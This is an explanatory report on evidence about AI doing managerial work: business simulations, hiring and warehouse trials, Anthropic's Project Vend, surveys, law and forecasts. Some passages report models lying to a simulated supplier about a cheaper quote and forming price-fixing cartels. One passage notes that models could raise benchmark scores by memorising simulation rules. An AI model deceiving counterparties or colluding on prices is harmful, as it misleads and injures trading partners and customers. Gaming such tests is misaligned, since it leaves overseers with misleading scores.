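The models were worst at learning prices. They needed a median of 30 offers for each player they signed, and even Claude Fable 5 needed nine. The informed script needed one because it could read the seller's lowest acceptable price. A buyer for the retail chain who made 30 offers for each supply contract would take up a lot of management time and exhaust the suppliers' patience.

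Wang and colleagues also put all 15 models and the careful script in one league, so when one signed a player, the others could not. Claude Fable 5 again had the highest score, but it won only four titles, and ten models won at least one. The four highest-scoring runs against scripted clubs had each kept the title through to the last year. This suggests that an early lead is much harder to keep when competitors adapt, though the shared league was run only once, in one world.

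In that league, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players. It wrote a similar note in year 19 but finished with about 2.1 billion credits unspent. An expert grading either note would probably have approved of it. The failure was visible only because the simulation also recorded the model's later actions.

The models' ranking also depended on how long the simulation ran. In one of the three worlds, DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished twelfth. The ranking after five years had a correlation of only 0.19 with the final ranking, and the correlation rose to 0.78 after 15 years. If real management is similar, a chain that tried several AI managers for a year and kept the most profitable might often pick the wrong one.

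### Why simple rules win in one simulation and fail in the other

A program following simple rules beat every model at NovaMind, but at the football club the three scripts without hidden information permanently lost their jobs in seven of nine runs. The main difference is that NovaMind's program had the advertising table and settings chosen with hindsight, while the careful football script had neither and had to judge players from the same biased reports as the models. When Wang and colleagues gave a script access to the hidden information, it outscored every model on average.

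Both results indicate that inside knowledge is worth more than the models' judgement, at least for now. They also suggest that models are much better than fixed rules when neither has inside knowledge, although only the football simulation tests this directly.

The markets may explain part of the difference. At NovaMind, a company could prosper for 500 days by serving one customer group at fixed prices. In the football market, a club's prices rise with repeated dealings. To separate these explanations, researchers could run NovaMind's program in new worlds, without the advertising table and with its settings fixed in advance. If the program still beat the models, that would show that fixed rules are enough at NovaMind.

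### Whether the simulations measure the same ability

If these tests measured a general ability to manage, models that did well in one should usually do well in the other. The table ranks the eleven models tested in both simulations by their best result at NovaMind and by their average score at the football club.

| Model | Rank at NovaMind | Rank at the football club |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 1 |
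| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 11 |
| GLM 5.2 | 8 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 7 |

The correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.18. Kimi K2.6 came second at the football club but lost more than 95 percent of its cash in its best run at NovaMind. With so few models and runs, the true correlation could be much higher. Still, a forecaster shouldn't treat a score in either simulation as a measure of how well a model would run a retail chain.

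### What the simulations leave out

NovaMind has no employees. When the model spends $6,000 a day on development, the product improves according to a formula. A real chief executive would have to spend that money on engineers, who might resign or hide delays until it was too late to fix them. Chen and colleagues also left out legal compliance, security and fundraising, and reduced the product to a single number for quality.

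The football club comes closer because players negotiate wages and their contracts run out, but fixed rules determine how they respond. The formal model behind MA-Gym allows workers to put their own tasks ahead of the overall goal, so researchers could build simulations with less cooperative staff. But they would need evidence from real workplaces of how often people lie or quit.

Information is also unusually easy to find, because everything that NovaMind's model can learn is in a database, a report, a message or a social media feed. The executives Mintzberg studied got much of their information from conversation and gossip, and part of their skill was knowing whom to ask.

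A simulated business can also reward behaviour that would ruin a real one. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper quote. The model also formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Vending Times reports that models also coordinated prices in the August test, until GPT-5.6 Sol undercut the minimum price it had suggested. Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, so profiting from it in a simulation doesn't show that a model could make the same money legally.

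Using language models as suppliers creates another loophole. Chen and colleagues point out that a simulated supplier in Vending-Bench can reward promises that no real business would believe. They avoided this at NovaMind by calculating almost everything with fixed rules, but a model can learn those rules too.

### What happens when developers train on them

The NovaMind program beat all 16 models after a search of only 24 combinations of settings, so little optimisation may be necessary. A developer could give a model far more practice than that. The simulations are also fast, since scripts can play all 20 football seasons in 76 seconds on a single processor core.

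Wang and colleagues keep the scored worlds secret until each round of testing ends, so developers can't train on them beforehand. But every world has the same rules, so a model could learn from practice how much a rejected bid raises the next price. Its score might then rise quickly without any improvement in how it handles real suppliers.

A sudden jump in these scores would therefore be weak evidence that AI managers were close. Researchers could test what a model had learned by changing the simulation's rules without warning, for example by making customers care more about reliability than price. A model that had learned to investigate an unfamiliar business would detect the change and adjust, while one that had memorised how NovaMind works would keep making the same choices and lose money.

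### The case for simulation anyway

Simulations are still the only cheap way to observe years of decisions. Claude Fable 5's best 500-day run at NovaMind cost $265 in model fees. The earlier comparison of two purchasing policies needed 3,200 real firms for a year. At the same price per run, 3,200 simulated runs would cost about $850,000, and researchers could finish them much sooner.

A simulation can also put different managers in the same circumstances. Chen and colleagues use separate random numbers for different parts of the business, so changing a price doesn't change which new customer groups the company discovers through market research. Researchers can therefore see more clearly what a decision caused.

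Poor results are easier to interpret than good ones. If a model keeps going bankrupt in a business with no staff disputes, lawsuits or investors, an owner has good reason not to trust it with a real company. But an unsuitable harness may have caused the failure, and the four people who lost their football jobs might manage real organisations well. A good result shows only that a model can handle the difficulties the designers included.

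Researchers could make both kinds of result more informative by testing experienced managers alongside people who have never managed anything, after giving everyone time to learn the controls. If the experienced managers did no better, high scores would be poor evidence of managerial ability. If they did much better, the gap between the two groups would give a useful scale for judging AI scores. Each person who completed the football simulation took four to ten hours, so such a study would take less time than a year of trials in real shops.

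## AI doing managerial work in real organisations

Experiments inside real firms have mostly tested one part of a manager's job at a time, such as interviewing applicants or handing out tasks. They are the strongest evidence available because they randomly assigned who dealt with the AI. Case reports, surveys and employment records cover more of the job, but they make it harder to tell what AI caused.

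### AI that interviews applicants

The largest trial took place at PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits staff for other companies. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) followed 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants who passed a first screening were randomly assigned a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, reports 67,056 randomised applications, 53,660 of them in the direct comparison between human and AI interviewers.

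The AI agent used the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Whether the AI or a recruiter held the interview, a human recruiter then reviewed it with the applicant's results on a standard test and decided whether to make an offer. The trial therefore tested AI only at collecting information for hiring decisions.

| Measure | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
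|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Interviews that covered enough of the required topics | 39% | 42% |
| Surveyed applicants who reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

Applicants in the AI group were 12 percent more likely to receive an offer, 18 percent more likely to start a job and 17 percent more likely to stay for at least a month. Most of the gain came from the extra offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were only 6 percent more likely both to start work and to be there a month later.

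Recruiters gave the AI-led interviews higher scores, mainly by moving applicants from low to medium, and relied more on the language test when deciding. They may have been more generous towards interviews they had not conducted themselves. But if they had only lowered their standards, the extra hires should have left sooner, and they did not. In a later version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

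PSG's recruiters had predicted the opposite, expecting the AI to conduct worse interviews and produce fewer offers and lower retention. This is only one wrong prediction, but it is a reason to be cautious about forecasts that rely on managers' own estimates of how soon AI could do part of their work.

The AI interviews also had drawbacks. About 5 percent of applicants ended the conversation because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical trouble in 7 percent of cases. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI-led interviews, which offset some of the work saved. Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist after the study ended. He and Henkel had registered their plan in advance, which limits how far a connection to PSG could have shaped the results.

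The trial needed to be large because the effect was small. Reliably detecting a rise from 8.70 to 9.73 percent takes about 12,600 applicants per group, by the same reasoning as in the earlier comparison of purchasing policies. If the retail chain gets 100 applications a year for its shop manager posts, it would need about 250 years to repeat the test. A month's employment is also weak evidence of whether someone can run a shop. According to Chicago Booth Review, Jabarian thinks current voice AI is best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

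*Better Together* (2025) describes a trial in which AI had more influence over who was hired. About 37,000 people applied for a junior software engineering job advertised on LinkedIn. Seventy percent of them, chosen at random, were invited to an AI-led interview of up to 45 minutes, and recruiters used the AI's assessments to pick finalists. For the other 30 percent, recruiters read résumés as usual. Thirty-five people from each group went on to a final interview with a human.

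Finalists from the AI route did better in the final interview, but the size of their advantage is uncertain because there were only 35 from each route. The AI route had about 26,000 applicants, compared with 11,000 for the other. Unless the interview put off more than half of those invited, this larger pool should have produced somewhat stronger finalists even if both methods were equally good. Because the other route had no early interview, the trial can't separate the value of AI from the value of interviewing more people.

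### AI that assigns work

*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* reports a 15-day experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where workers receive lists of products to collect. The same rule determined everyone's lists, but half of the workers received theirs from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm, and the other half from a human distributor. The workers in the machine group rated their assignments as fairer than the other group did, by about one standard deviation, and picked products 15.56 to 17.86 percent more efficiently.

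The machine was no better at deciding who should do what, and UCLA Anderson Review attributes the gain to how the firm framed the assignment. Workers may suspect a human manager of favouritism but not a machine. If so, an AI manager could raise output with ordinary judgement, at least in jobs where staff care more about equal treatment than personal recognition. Fifteen days is too short to show whether workers would still trust the machine after a bad month under it.

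Workers also have knowledge that an algorithm lacks, and they act on it. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes another Alibaba experiment, on software that tells workers how to pack orders. The researchers changed the software to anticipate when workers would depart from its instructions. The rate of departures fell from 30.1 to 24.5 percent, and packing became 4.5 percent faster for the packages where workers were most likely to disagree. Because departures remained common even after the change, an AI manager's plans would be wrong if they assumed that staff follow every instruction.

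In a third Alibaba experiment, people supervised the AI. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) covers 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. One group of workers oversaw an AI agent in the chats it could handle and dealt with the rest themselves, while the other group handled every chat themselves. Alibaba paid workers for the chats the AI handled as well as for their own. The day after the experiment ended, Alibaba began giving the system to all its workers. Adoption can therefore be very fast when a firm keeps its staff in charge and the results arrive within minutes, but neither condition holds for an AI system that appoints shop managers.

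### The electronics plant and the ten-year claim

A case in China went further towards letting software choose staff, though with a much weaker design. In the summer of 2020, an electronics plant in Kunshan could not fill its assembly line jobs and asked two management consultants who had worked for it before for help. *The Emerging Technology in Hiring* (Chang and Cheng, 2025) describes the selection model they built.

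They started with the plant's 25 best workers out of 250, measured by output and defects. These workers answered questionnaires about their personality and interests, and their managers rated their experience and fit with the job. The model looked for patterns in the answers. The plant then advertised online and received 1,072 applications in a week, of which 967 met the managers' requirements for age, nationality and schooling. The model selected 122 of these applicants without interviews. The plant's management board approved the offers, and its personnel staff sent them.

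Chang and Cheng acknowledge that the plant did not track how well the new workers performed. There was also no comparison group, so the 122 might have been no better than 122 people drawn at random from the 967. One check on the model confirmed that it classified anyone with the chosen pattern as a top performer, which it would do whether or not the pattern predicted good work. Because the model was trained only on the best workers, it could not identify what distinguished them from the rest. If most of the plant's staff were calm under pressure, calmness would appear in the pattern even though it would not help with selection.

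The plant could have tested the model cheaply by hiring 60 applicants the model chose and 60 picked at random from the same pool, then comparing the two groups' output and defects. Assembly work suits such a test because the results arrive within weeks.

*AI could be your next line manager* (2026), an article for general readers republished by QOSHE, uses the research to make a much larger claim, that AI could be managing people on a large scale within ten years. The plant's experience gives almost no support for that date. Sorting questionnaires is only one step in hiring, which is only one part of management. A ten-year forecast also requires knowing how fast AI is improving, which a single project can't show. The model's weaknesses aren't evidence against the claim either, because it predates today's language models. Chang and Cheng wrote that the model would probably not work for jobs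 that demand more thought, and managing people is surely one of those.

The claim may still be true, depending on what "managing" means. If it includes software that allocates tasks and monitors workers, the claim came true years ago. But if it means holding a line manager's post, a case in which people wrote the requirements, approved the offers and trained the recruits gives very little evidence either way.

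### A shop run by Claude

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave an AI system a wider job, running a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was little more than a refrigerator and some baskets. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set prices, found suppliers and answered customers, while Andon Labs staff did the physical work, such as restocking.

Anthropic's account, *Project Vend*, reports that the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The largest drop came when Claude bought a batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost. Claude also let customers talk it into discounts, told some to pay into a nonexistent account, and passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. These were errors in routine trading, where feedback came within days.

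A second phase later that year used newer Claude models, better record-keeping tools and another AI agent as "chief executive". Most weeks became profitable. Anthropic credited the improvement more to the new tools and to procedures such as checking costs before quoting a price than to the AI chief executive, which approved requests for favourable treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Claude also offered an employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, a mistake that simulated suppliers and customers would not have exposed.

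The customers were mostly Anthropic's staff, who enjoyed testing the system's limits, so it might have lost less money with ordinary shoppers, though they would also have been less forgiving of wrong orders. A shop with no employees of its own and people on call to fix problems is also very different from twelve shops with managers, rotas and leases. All the models involved are now old, so the losses are better evidence of which mistakes to look for than of what a current system would earn.

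### How much firms use AI to manage

*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to automate or support managerial tasks. Survey estimates of how common it is vary widely. The European Parliament's research service compares several of these surveys (EPRS, 2025). The table adds a study for the European Commission, which Desmarais (2025) reports for Euronews, and an employer survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

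| Survey | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks, 2024 | EU firms using algorithmic management | 14.5% |
| Study for the European Commission | European workplaces automating decisions managers traditionally made | About 25% |
| European Working Conditions Survey, 2024 | EU workers affected | 42.3% |
| Eurobarometer | EU workers affected | 51.3% |
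| OECD, four European countries | Firms with at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers | 79% |
| OECD, United States | The same | 90% |
| OECD, Japan | The same | 40% |

Part of the gap comes from counting workers instead of firms, since one large firm that uses such software affects many people. Definitions probably matter more. A program that records when staff clock in can count as a monitoring tool, and employers bought such tools long before language models were available. EPRS finds that most of the software assists managers and does not fully automate their decisions. A forecaster could therefore cite a figure of 90 percent that is correct, but only under a definition of AI management that has little to do with running a region.

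Records from developers show more directly what AI agents do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool lets an agent do things other than produce text, such as search a database, edit a file or send a payment. All the tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software, and developers distribute them in packages called servers.

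Software development and other computing work accounted for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together had 18 percent of the tools but only 5 percent of downloads. Even that 5 percent overstates managerial use, because the category includes share trading, online selling and spreadsheet tools. Education, personnel work and professional training had about 1 percent of the tools and less than 1 percent of downloads.

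Downloads are a rough guide to use. Stein could find them for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and they leave out tools that companies build privately or add to a chatbot with a click. They also don't show when an agent does business work through a general-purpose tool, such as ordering stock in a web browser. General-purpose tools grew from 41 to 50 percent of downloads over the period. On Smithery, a site that records uses instead of downloads, computing tools still had a share of about 80 percent, far ahead of tools for business work.

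However, agents are gaining more power to act. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Companies have been more cautious about letting agents work unsupervised. Stein cites a survey of practitioners in which 68 percent of those deploying agents typically let them take no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. With a ten-step limit, the agent in the earlier cost example, which takes one step every 86 seconds, would need a person about every 14 minutes.

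### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a much higher figure for its own work, saying that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads this work under human supervision. The figure is the share of the work that Claude directs, not the share of management posts it has taken over.

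Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A model might overestimate Claude's part in the work, or judge a record differently from the researchers who were there. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's scores. Only a very large error in the ratings could account for the whole rise, so Claude is probably directing much more of the research than it was in February.

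That matters for forecasts of AI managers because choosing what to try next and responding to results are part of a manager's job. But someone can lead research without directing any employees or handling their requests for time off. Many experiments also finish in hours or days, so Claude can change course soon after a poor choice, and a failed experiment can usually be run again. The index is good evidence that AI systems can take the lead in technical work with quick feedback, but weak evidence about the appointments and supplier contracts that make up the slower half of the regional manager's quarter.

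### Whether firms employ fewer managers

The largest study of whether AI is replacing managers found that firms that adopted AI sought more of them. Giné summarises the research, done with three colleagues on 375 million US job postings from 2010 to 2022, in *AI is increasing demand for managers*. For each additional percentage point of AI adoption, a firm's management vacancies rose by 2.5 to 7.5 percent, and the share of managers among its vacancies rose by 0.4 to 1.4 percent.

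If the 0.4 percent figure is a relative increase in the managers' share of vacancies, as the wording suggests, firms that adopted AI were mostly hiring more people in general, with a slight tilt towards managers. Management vacancies equal total vacancies multiplied by the managers' share, so a 2.5 percent rise in management vacancies implies a rise of about 2.1 percent in total vacancies. At the top of the ranges, the implied rise in total vacancies is about 6 percent. Growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, in which case AI did not cause all of the extra hiring.

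The increase was largest in manufacturing. The pattern in finance was less clear, possibly because finance firms had already automated a great deal. Giné attributes the increase to the need for someone to decide how to use the technology and check its output. That explanation fits the AI of the period, which predicted demand or sorted applications while people made the decisions. The data end in 2022, just as language models were reaching the public, so the study can't show what happens when software can assign work and follow it up. A rise in vacancies also doesn't necessarily mean a rise in jobs, since a firm that loses managers quickly will advertise for more without employing more.

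Companies can also remove management layers for reasons other than AI. Giné notes that earlier digital technology, such as email and company-wide planning software, made organisations flatter, with fewer managers in charge of larger teams. When Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, it mentioned both fewer layers and the promise of AI. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then told investors that the cuts were a matter of culture and were not really driven by AI, at least not yet.

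An announcement of this kind gives the company's stated motive for the cuts, and a company has a reason to cite AI rather than weak sales, because it makes the cuts sound like progress instead of trouble. To measure substitution, a researcher would have to find out who does the work afterwards. Suppose a chain with 36 shops and three regional managers buys an AI system and dismisses one of the three. The payroll would look the same whether the system had taken over a third of the work or the two remaining managers were each looking after 18 shops and working longer hours.

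A chain could separate the two by introducing the system in randomly chosen regions and recording managers' hours, staff turnover and profits in every region for a year or more. Without such a comparison, changes in the number of managers, including the rise up to 2022, are weak evidence about whether AI can manage.

### How people respond to an AI boss

The evidence so far does not show that workers generally refuse AI supervisors, though they could resist even competent ones. In Jabarian and Henkel's trial, 78 percent of applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, although applicants found the AI interviews less natural. Those who chose the AI had lower test scores on average, so a firm that offers both options should expect the two groups of applicants to differ.

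Opinion surveys give similar but less useful results. The World Economic Forum's *How artificial intelligence is redefining the role of manager* (2019) describes a survey of 8,370 people in ten countries, in which almost two-thirds said they would trust a robot's orders over their manager's. Few of them can have taken orders from a robot, and many were probably expressing dissatisfaction with their manager. People who have taken orders from a machine seem less enthusiastic. DeGroote School of Business' *How will AI impact the workforce* describes an experiment in which a robot supervised people through a series of difficult tasks. The robot influenced their behaviour, but many were very uncomfortable with having it in charge.

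Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender bias in perception of human managers extends to AI managers*, found that participants' gender bias about human managers carried over to AI ones. They put people into teams of three under a human or AI manager presented as male, female or of no stated gender, and the manager picked the best performer. A company could leave its AI manager's gender unstated, but staff might infer one from its name or voice.

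These encounters were all short, and most carried little risk. An applicant talks to the interviewer once, whereas an employee may depend on the same manager for years of shifts, pay rises and references. EPRS finds that algorithmic management often makes work more intense, even with human oversight. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), which gives the trade unions' view, reports that 55 percent of US firms in the OECD survey monitor workers' conversations. Desmarais reports that European unions find it hard to negotiate over such systems and want a new EU directive. If staff come to see an AI manager mainly as surveillance, the goodwill in the Alibaba warehouse may not last.

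### Who answers for the decisions

In the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, managers said that these tools often improved their decisions, but they also complained of unclear accountability and of logic they could not easily follow. Legally, a company can't pass responsibility to its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

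The retail chain would therefore be responsible for a price-fixing agreement or an unlawful dismissal even if no employee had known about it. For this reason, owners may keep people involved in decisions even after the systems can work without their help. How long they do so will depend partly on how often the systems cause expensive legal trouble. The price-fixing in Andon Labs' simulations suggests that this is a real concern.

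European law restricts automated decisions about staff more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. One exception is when a contract makes such a decision necessary, but even then the person can demand that a human review the case. Letting an AI system dismiss a shop manager without human involvement would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

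The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to recruit staff, decide on promotion or dismissal, monitor performance, or allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. Once the duties for such systems apply, employers will have to assign competent people to oversee them. Choosing a supplier or changing a product's price involves no decision about an employee, so an AI system could take over purchasing and pricing with far fewer legal obstacles than hiring.

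Company law also limits AI's role at board level. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being, so an AI system can't hold a board seat there unless the state changes its law. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires each company to have at least one director who is a natural person, and it obliges directors to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care.

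These rules would not stop the retail chain from giving an AI system a regional manager's work, since a regional manager is not usually a director. They also would not stop a board from following an AI system's advice on almost everything. A British director who approved the system's proposals without reading them could breach the duty of care, but a court would normally hear about it only after something had gone badly wrong.

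## Published forecasts and why they differ by decades

Few published forecasts give a date for AI doing managerial work. Those few are mostly from consultancies and business surveys, and the dates in several have already passed. AI researchers and professional forecasters usually predict something broader or narrower, such as AI that can do every job or all of one company's programming, so their dates apply to managers only indirectly.

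### The long-predicted end of middle management

In *Management in the 1980's*, published in 1958, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler expected middle management to shrink and divide. Some jobs would lose status and pay because computers had taken the judgement out of them, others would move up, and top managers would take back decisions they had delegated. This forecast was more modest than its reputation. Lee, for example, summarises it as a prediction that computers would eliminate middle management. Other writers of the time did expect middle managers to vanish by 1980.

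Companies did cut managers in the decades that followed. *Middle Management Downsizing*, a study in *Management Science*, notes that nearly all of the thousand largest US firms claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s, and that some observers attributed this to information technology. But earlier research had found that the technology increased middle management, and thirty years of studies had given inconsistent results. One proposed explanation was that the effect depended on who controlled decisions. A head office that kept control could use computers to do without middle managers, while a firm that had delegated decisions would find more for them to do.

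Peter Drucker, a widely read writer on management, made a bolder forecast in *The Coming of the New Organization* (Harvard Business Review, 1988). He predicted that within twenty years a typical large business would have less than half as many levels of management and "no more than a third the managers". He described one company that asked what information its managers needed and where it came from, and found that perhaps six of its 14 layers of management existed only because nobody had asked before. By 2008, when the twenty years were up, many firms had become flatter, but the US economy had more managers than in 1988. Economy-wide figures can't settle a claim about the typical large firm, though a two-thirds fall would have been hard to miss.

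Lee starts from almost the same premise as Drucker, that an organisation is in effect an information system, and thinks flattening may work this time. He expects a short chain of command in which each person below the executive team owns one result, such as a product or a market, from beginning to end. Drucker's version probably failed because relaying information was never the whole job. Software can now act on information as well as carry it, so the argument is stronger than it was in 1988. But Lee also concludes that managers become more valuable as AI takes on more work, and he forecasts fewer layers of management, still staffed by people.

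### Gartner's dated predictions

The research firm Gartner, which sells advice to executives who buy technology, predicted that by 2018 "more than 3 million workers globally" would have a "robo-boss" as their supervisor (Gartner, 2015). Another research firm, Horses for Sources, objected on its blog in *Why is Gartner spewing such irresponsible and unsubstantiated data about “robobosses”?*. Whether the prediction came true depends on what counts as a boss. Uber reported 3.9 million drivers at the end of 2018, and its software offered them trips, set fares and tracked their ratings. Uber alone fulfilled the forecast if that software counts as a boss, but the total was probably close to zero if a boss has to make the range of decisions a human supervisor makes.

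The meaning of a later forecast changed when Gartner repeated it. Gartner (2019) stated that "69% of what a manager currently does will be automated by 2024". Its examples were approving expenses, reviewing a project's status and onboarding new employees. Three months later, Gartner (2020) applied the 69 percent to managers' "routine work" in its headline, but applied almost the same figure to "the manager's workload" in the text. If routine work takes up half of a manager's week, the headline implies automating about 35 percent of the job, half as much as the text.

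The version of the forecast that covered managers' whole workload was wrong. In October 2024, shortly before the deadline, Gartner (2024) still described scheduling, reporting and performance monitoring as work that AI would automate in the future. Nobody can judge whether the headline version came true without a definition of routine work.

In 2024, Gartner predicted that through 2026 a fifth of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure, "eliminating more than half of current middle management positions". If this means half the positions in those organisations, and they have an average number of managers, AI would remove about a tenth of all middle management positions. The forecast period is almost over, and the vacancy data and corporate announcements available so far don't establish that AI has removed anywhere near that many.

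By September 2026 Gartner was giving rather different advice. Gartner (2026) reported that early AI investments had entered the "Trough of Disillusionment", its term for the slump in enthusiasm after early promises disappoint. It expected the most successful companies to use AI to strengthen employees' judgement, leadership and decision making instead of replacing them. The report doesn't withdraw the 2024 forecast, but companies that followed its advice would make that forecast less likely to come true.

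### A seat on the board

A forecast about company boards did better, at least if taken literally. In a survey for the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), 816 executives and experts in the technology sector said when they expected each of 21 possible changes. One was "the first Artificial Intelligence (AI) machine on a corporate board of directors". The average expected date was 2026. Only 45 percent expected it by 2025, the lowest share for any of the 21. The average leaves out everyone who answered "never", so it makes the respondents look more confident than they were.

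On 2 October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented SKAI, an AI system that it called an independent voting member of its board. According to the fund's *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reports that it can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters. At the first meeting SKAI took part in, the board reviewed nine months of results (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*). In August 2026 the fund's *Board of Directors* still listed SKAI alongside at least six people.

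Read literally, the forecast came true on time. It may already have been true when it was made, since Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced in 2014 that an algorithm would vote on its investments. Neither case is much evidence that AI can do a director's job well. Fergana News asked whether SKAI was a publicity stunt, and a single director could vote badly for years without changing a decision. Better evidence would be how often SKAI voted against the majority and how those decisions turned out.

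The respondents were far more confident about several changes that did not happen. 78 percent expected driverless cars to make up a tenth of cars on US roads by 2025, and 81 percent expected 3D printers to produce 5 percent of consumer products. Reaching a tenth of the market requires millions of separate purchases, whereas one enthusiastic organisation can bring about a "first". Forecasts of the first AI chief executive will therefore be a weak guide to how widely companies adopt AI managers.

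### What executives say

Some companies already claim to have an AI chief executive. A New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald reports that NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games company with 5,000 employees, appointed an "AI-driven rotating CEO" called Tang Yu in 2022. NetDragon says its AI staff carry out performance evaluations and mentoring, but its online chart of the management team did not include Tang Yu. The Polish rum company Dictador has also announced an AI chief executive. By contrast, Jack Ma, who then ran Alibaba, predicted in 2017 that in 30 years a robot would probably be on the cover of *Time* as the best chief executive.

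OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not "the first big company run by an AI CEO". The Business Times' *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO?*, which reports the remark, says Altman expects the difficulty to be that people may not accept an AI that can hire and fire at will. He could therefore imagine staying on as OpenAI's public face while AI did most of the work. Forecasters could disagree about whether an AI ran such a company, depending on whether they looked at who did the managerial work or who held the top post. Altman said he wants OpenAI to be first but gave no date, and his company sells the technology. Mark Zuckerberg has a narrower aim and is training an agent to do part of his job at Meta.

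In their article, the management scholars Nick Butler and Sverre Spoelstra think that an AI can only imitate leadership because it lacks empathy and ethical judgement, but they accept that it might do the job better if the job is to maximise efficiency and growth. Their argument is about what people should want from a leader. It does little to help predict whether twelve shops under an AI manager would make money, unless staff work worse for a manager when they know its concern for them is imitated. The short experiments on AI supervision did not test whether they do.

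In a 2023 survey by edX, an online learning company, 47 percent of executives agreed that "most" or "all" of the chief executive's role should be completely automated or replaced by AI. Writers on this subject quote that figure more often than any other survey result. EdX invited hundreds of chief executives and other executives and paid them a small amount, so the sample may not represent executives in general, and some respondents were judging their boss's job instead of their own. They also said what *should* happen, with no date, and a person can favour automating a job without believing that it is possible. EdX's founder, Anant Agarwal, addressed ability more directly. He estimated that AI could replace 80 percent of a chief executive's work, including writing, synthesising and exhorting employees, but did not say how he reached the number. His estimate is open to the same objection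 as counting Mintzberg's roles, because the other 20 percent may include the decisions for which the company employs a chief executive.

### General forecasts that would include managers

Forecasts about AI in general come from larger groups of people answering more careful questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of its panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. They made forecasts about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

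Because the 2050 date is conditional, an expert who holds both median views gives such AI only a 40 percent chance (0.8 × 0.5) of arriving by 2050, and that expert's unconditional median is later. AI could do managerial work before it meets the full definition, which requires it to excel in every office occupation, since management may not be the last one it masters. A retail chain might also find an average AI manager useful. The Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

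The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Grace, Stewart and colleagues conducted in autumn 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. When asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, the researchers gave a combined forecast of a 50 percent chance by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that people think of a job as more than a list of tasks, or that they have no settled view. In a similar survey a year earlier, the forecast for tasks was 2060.

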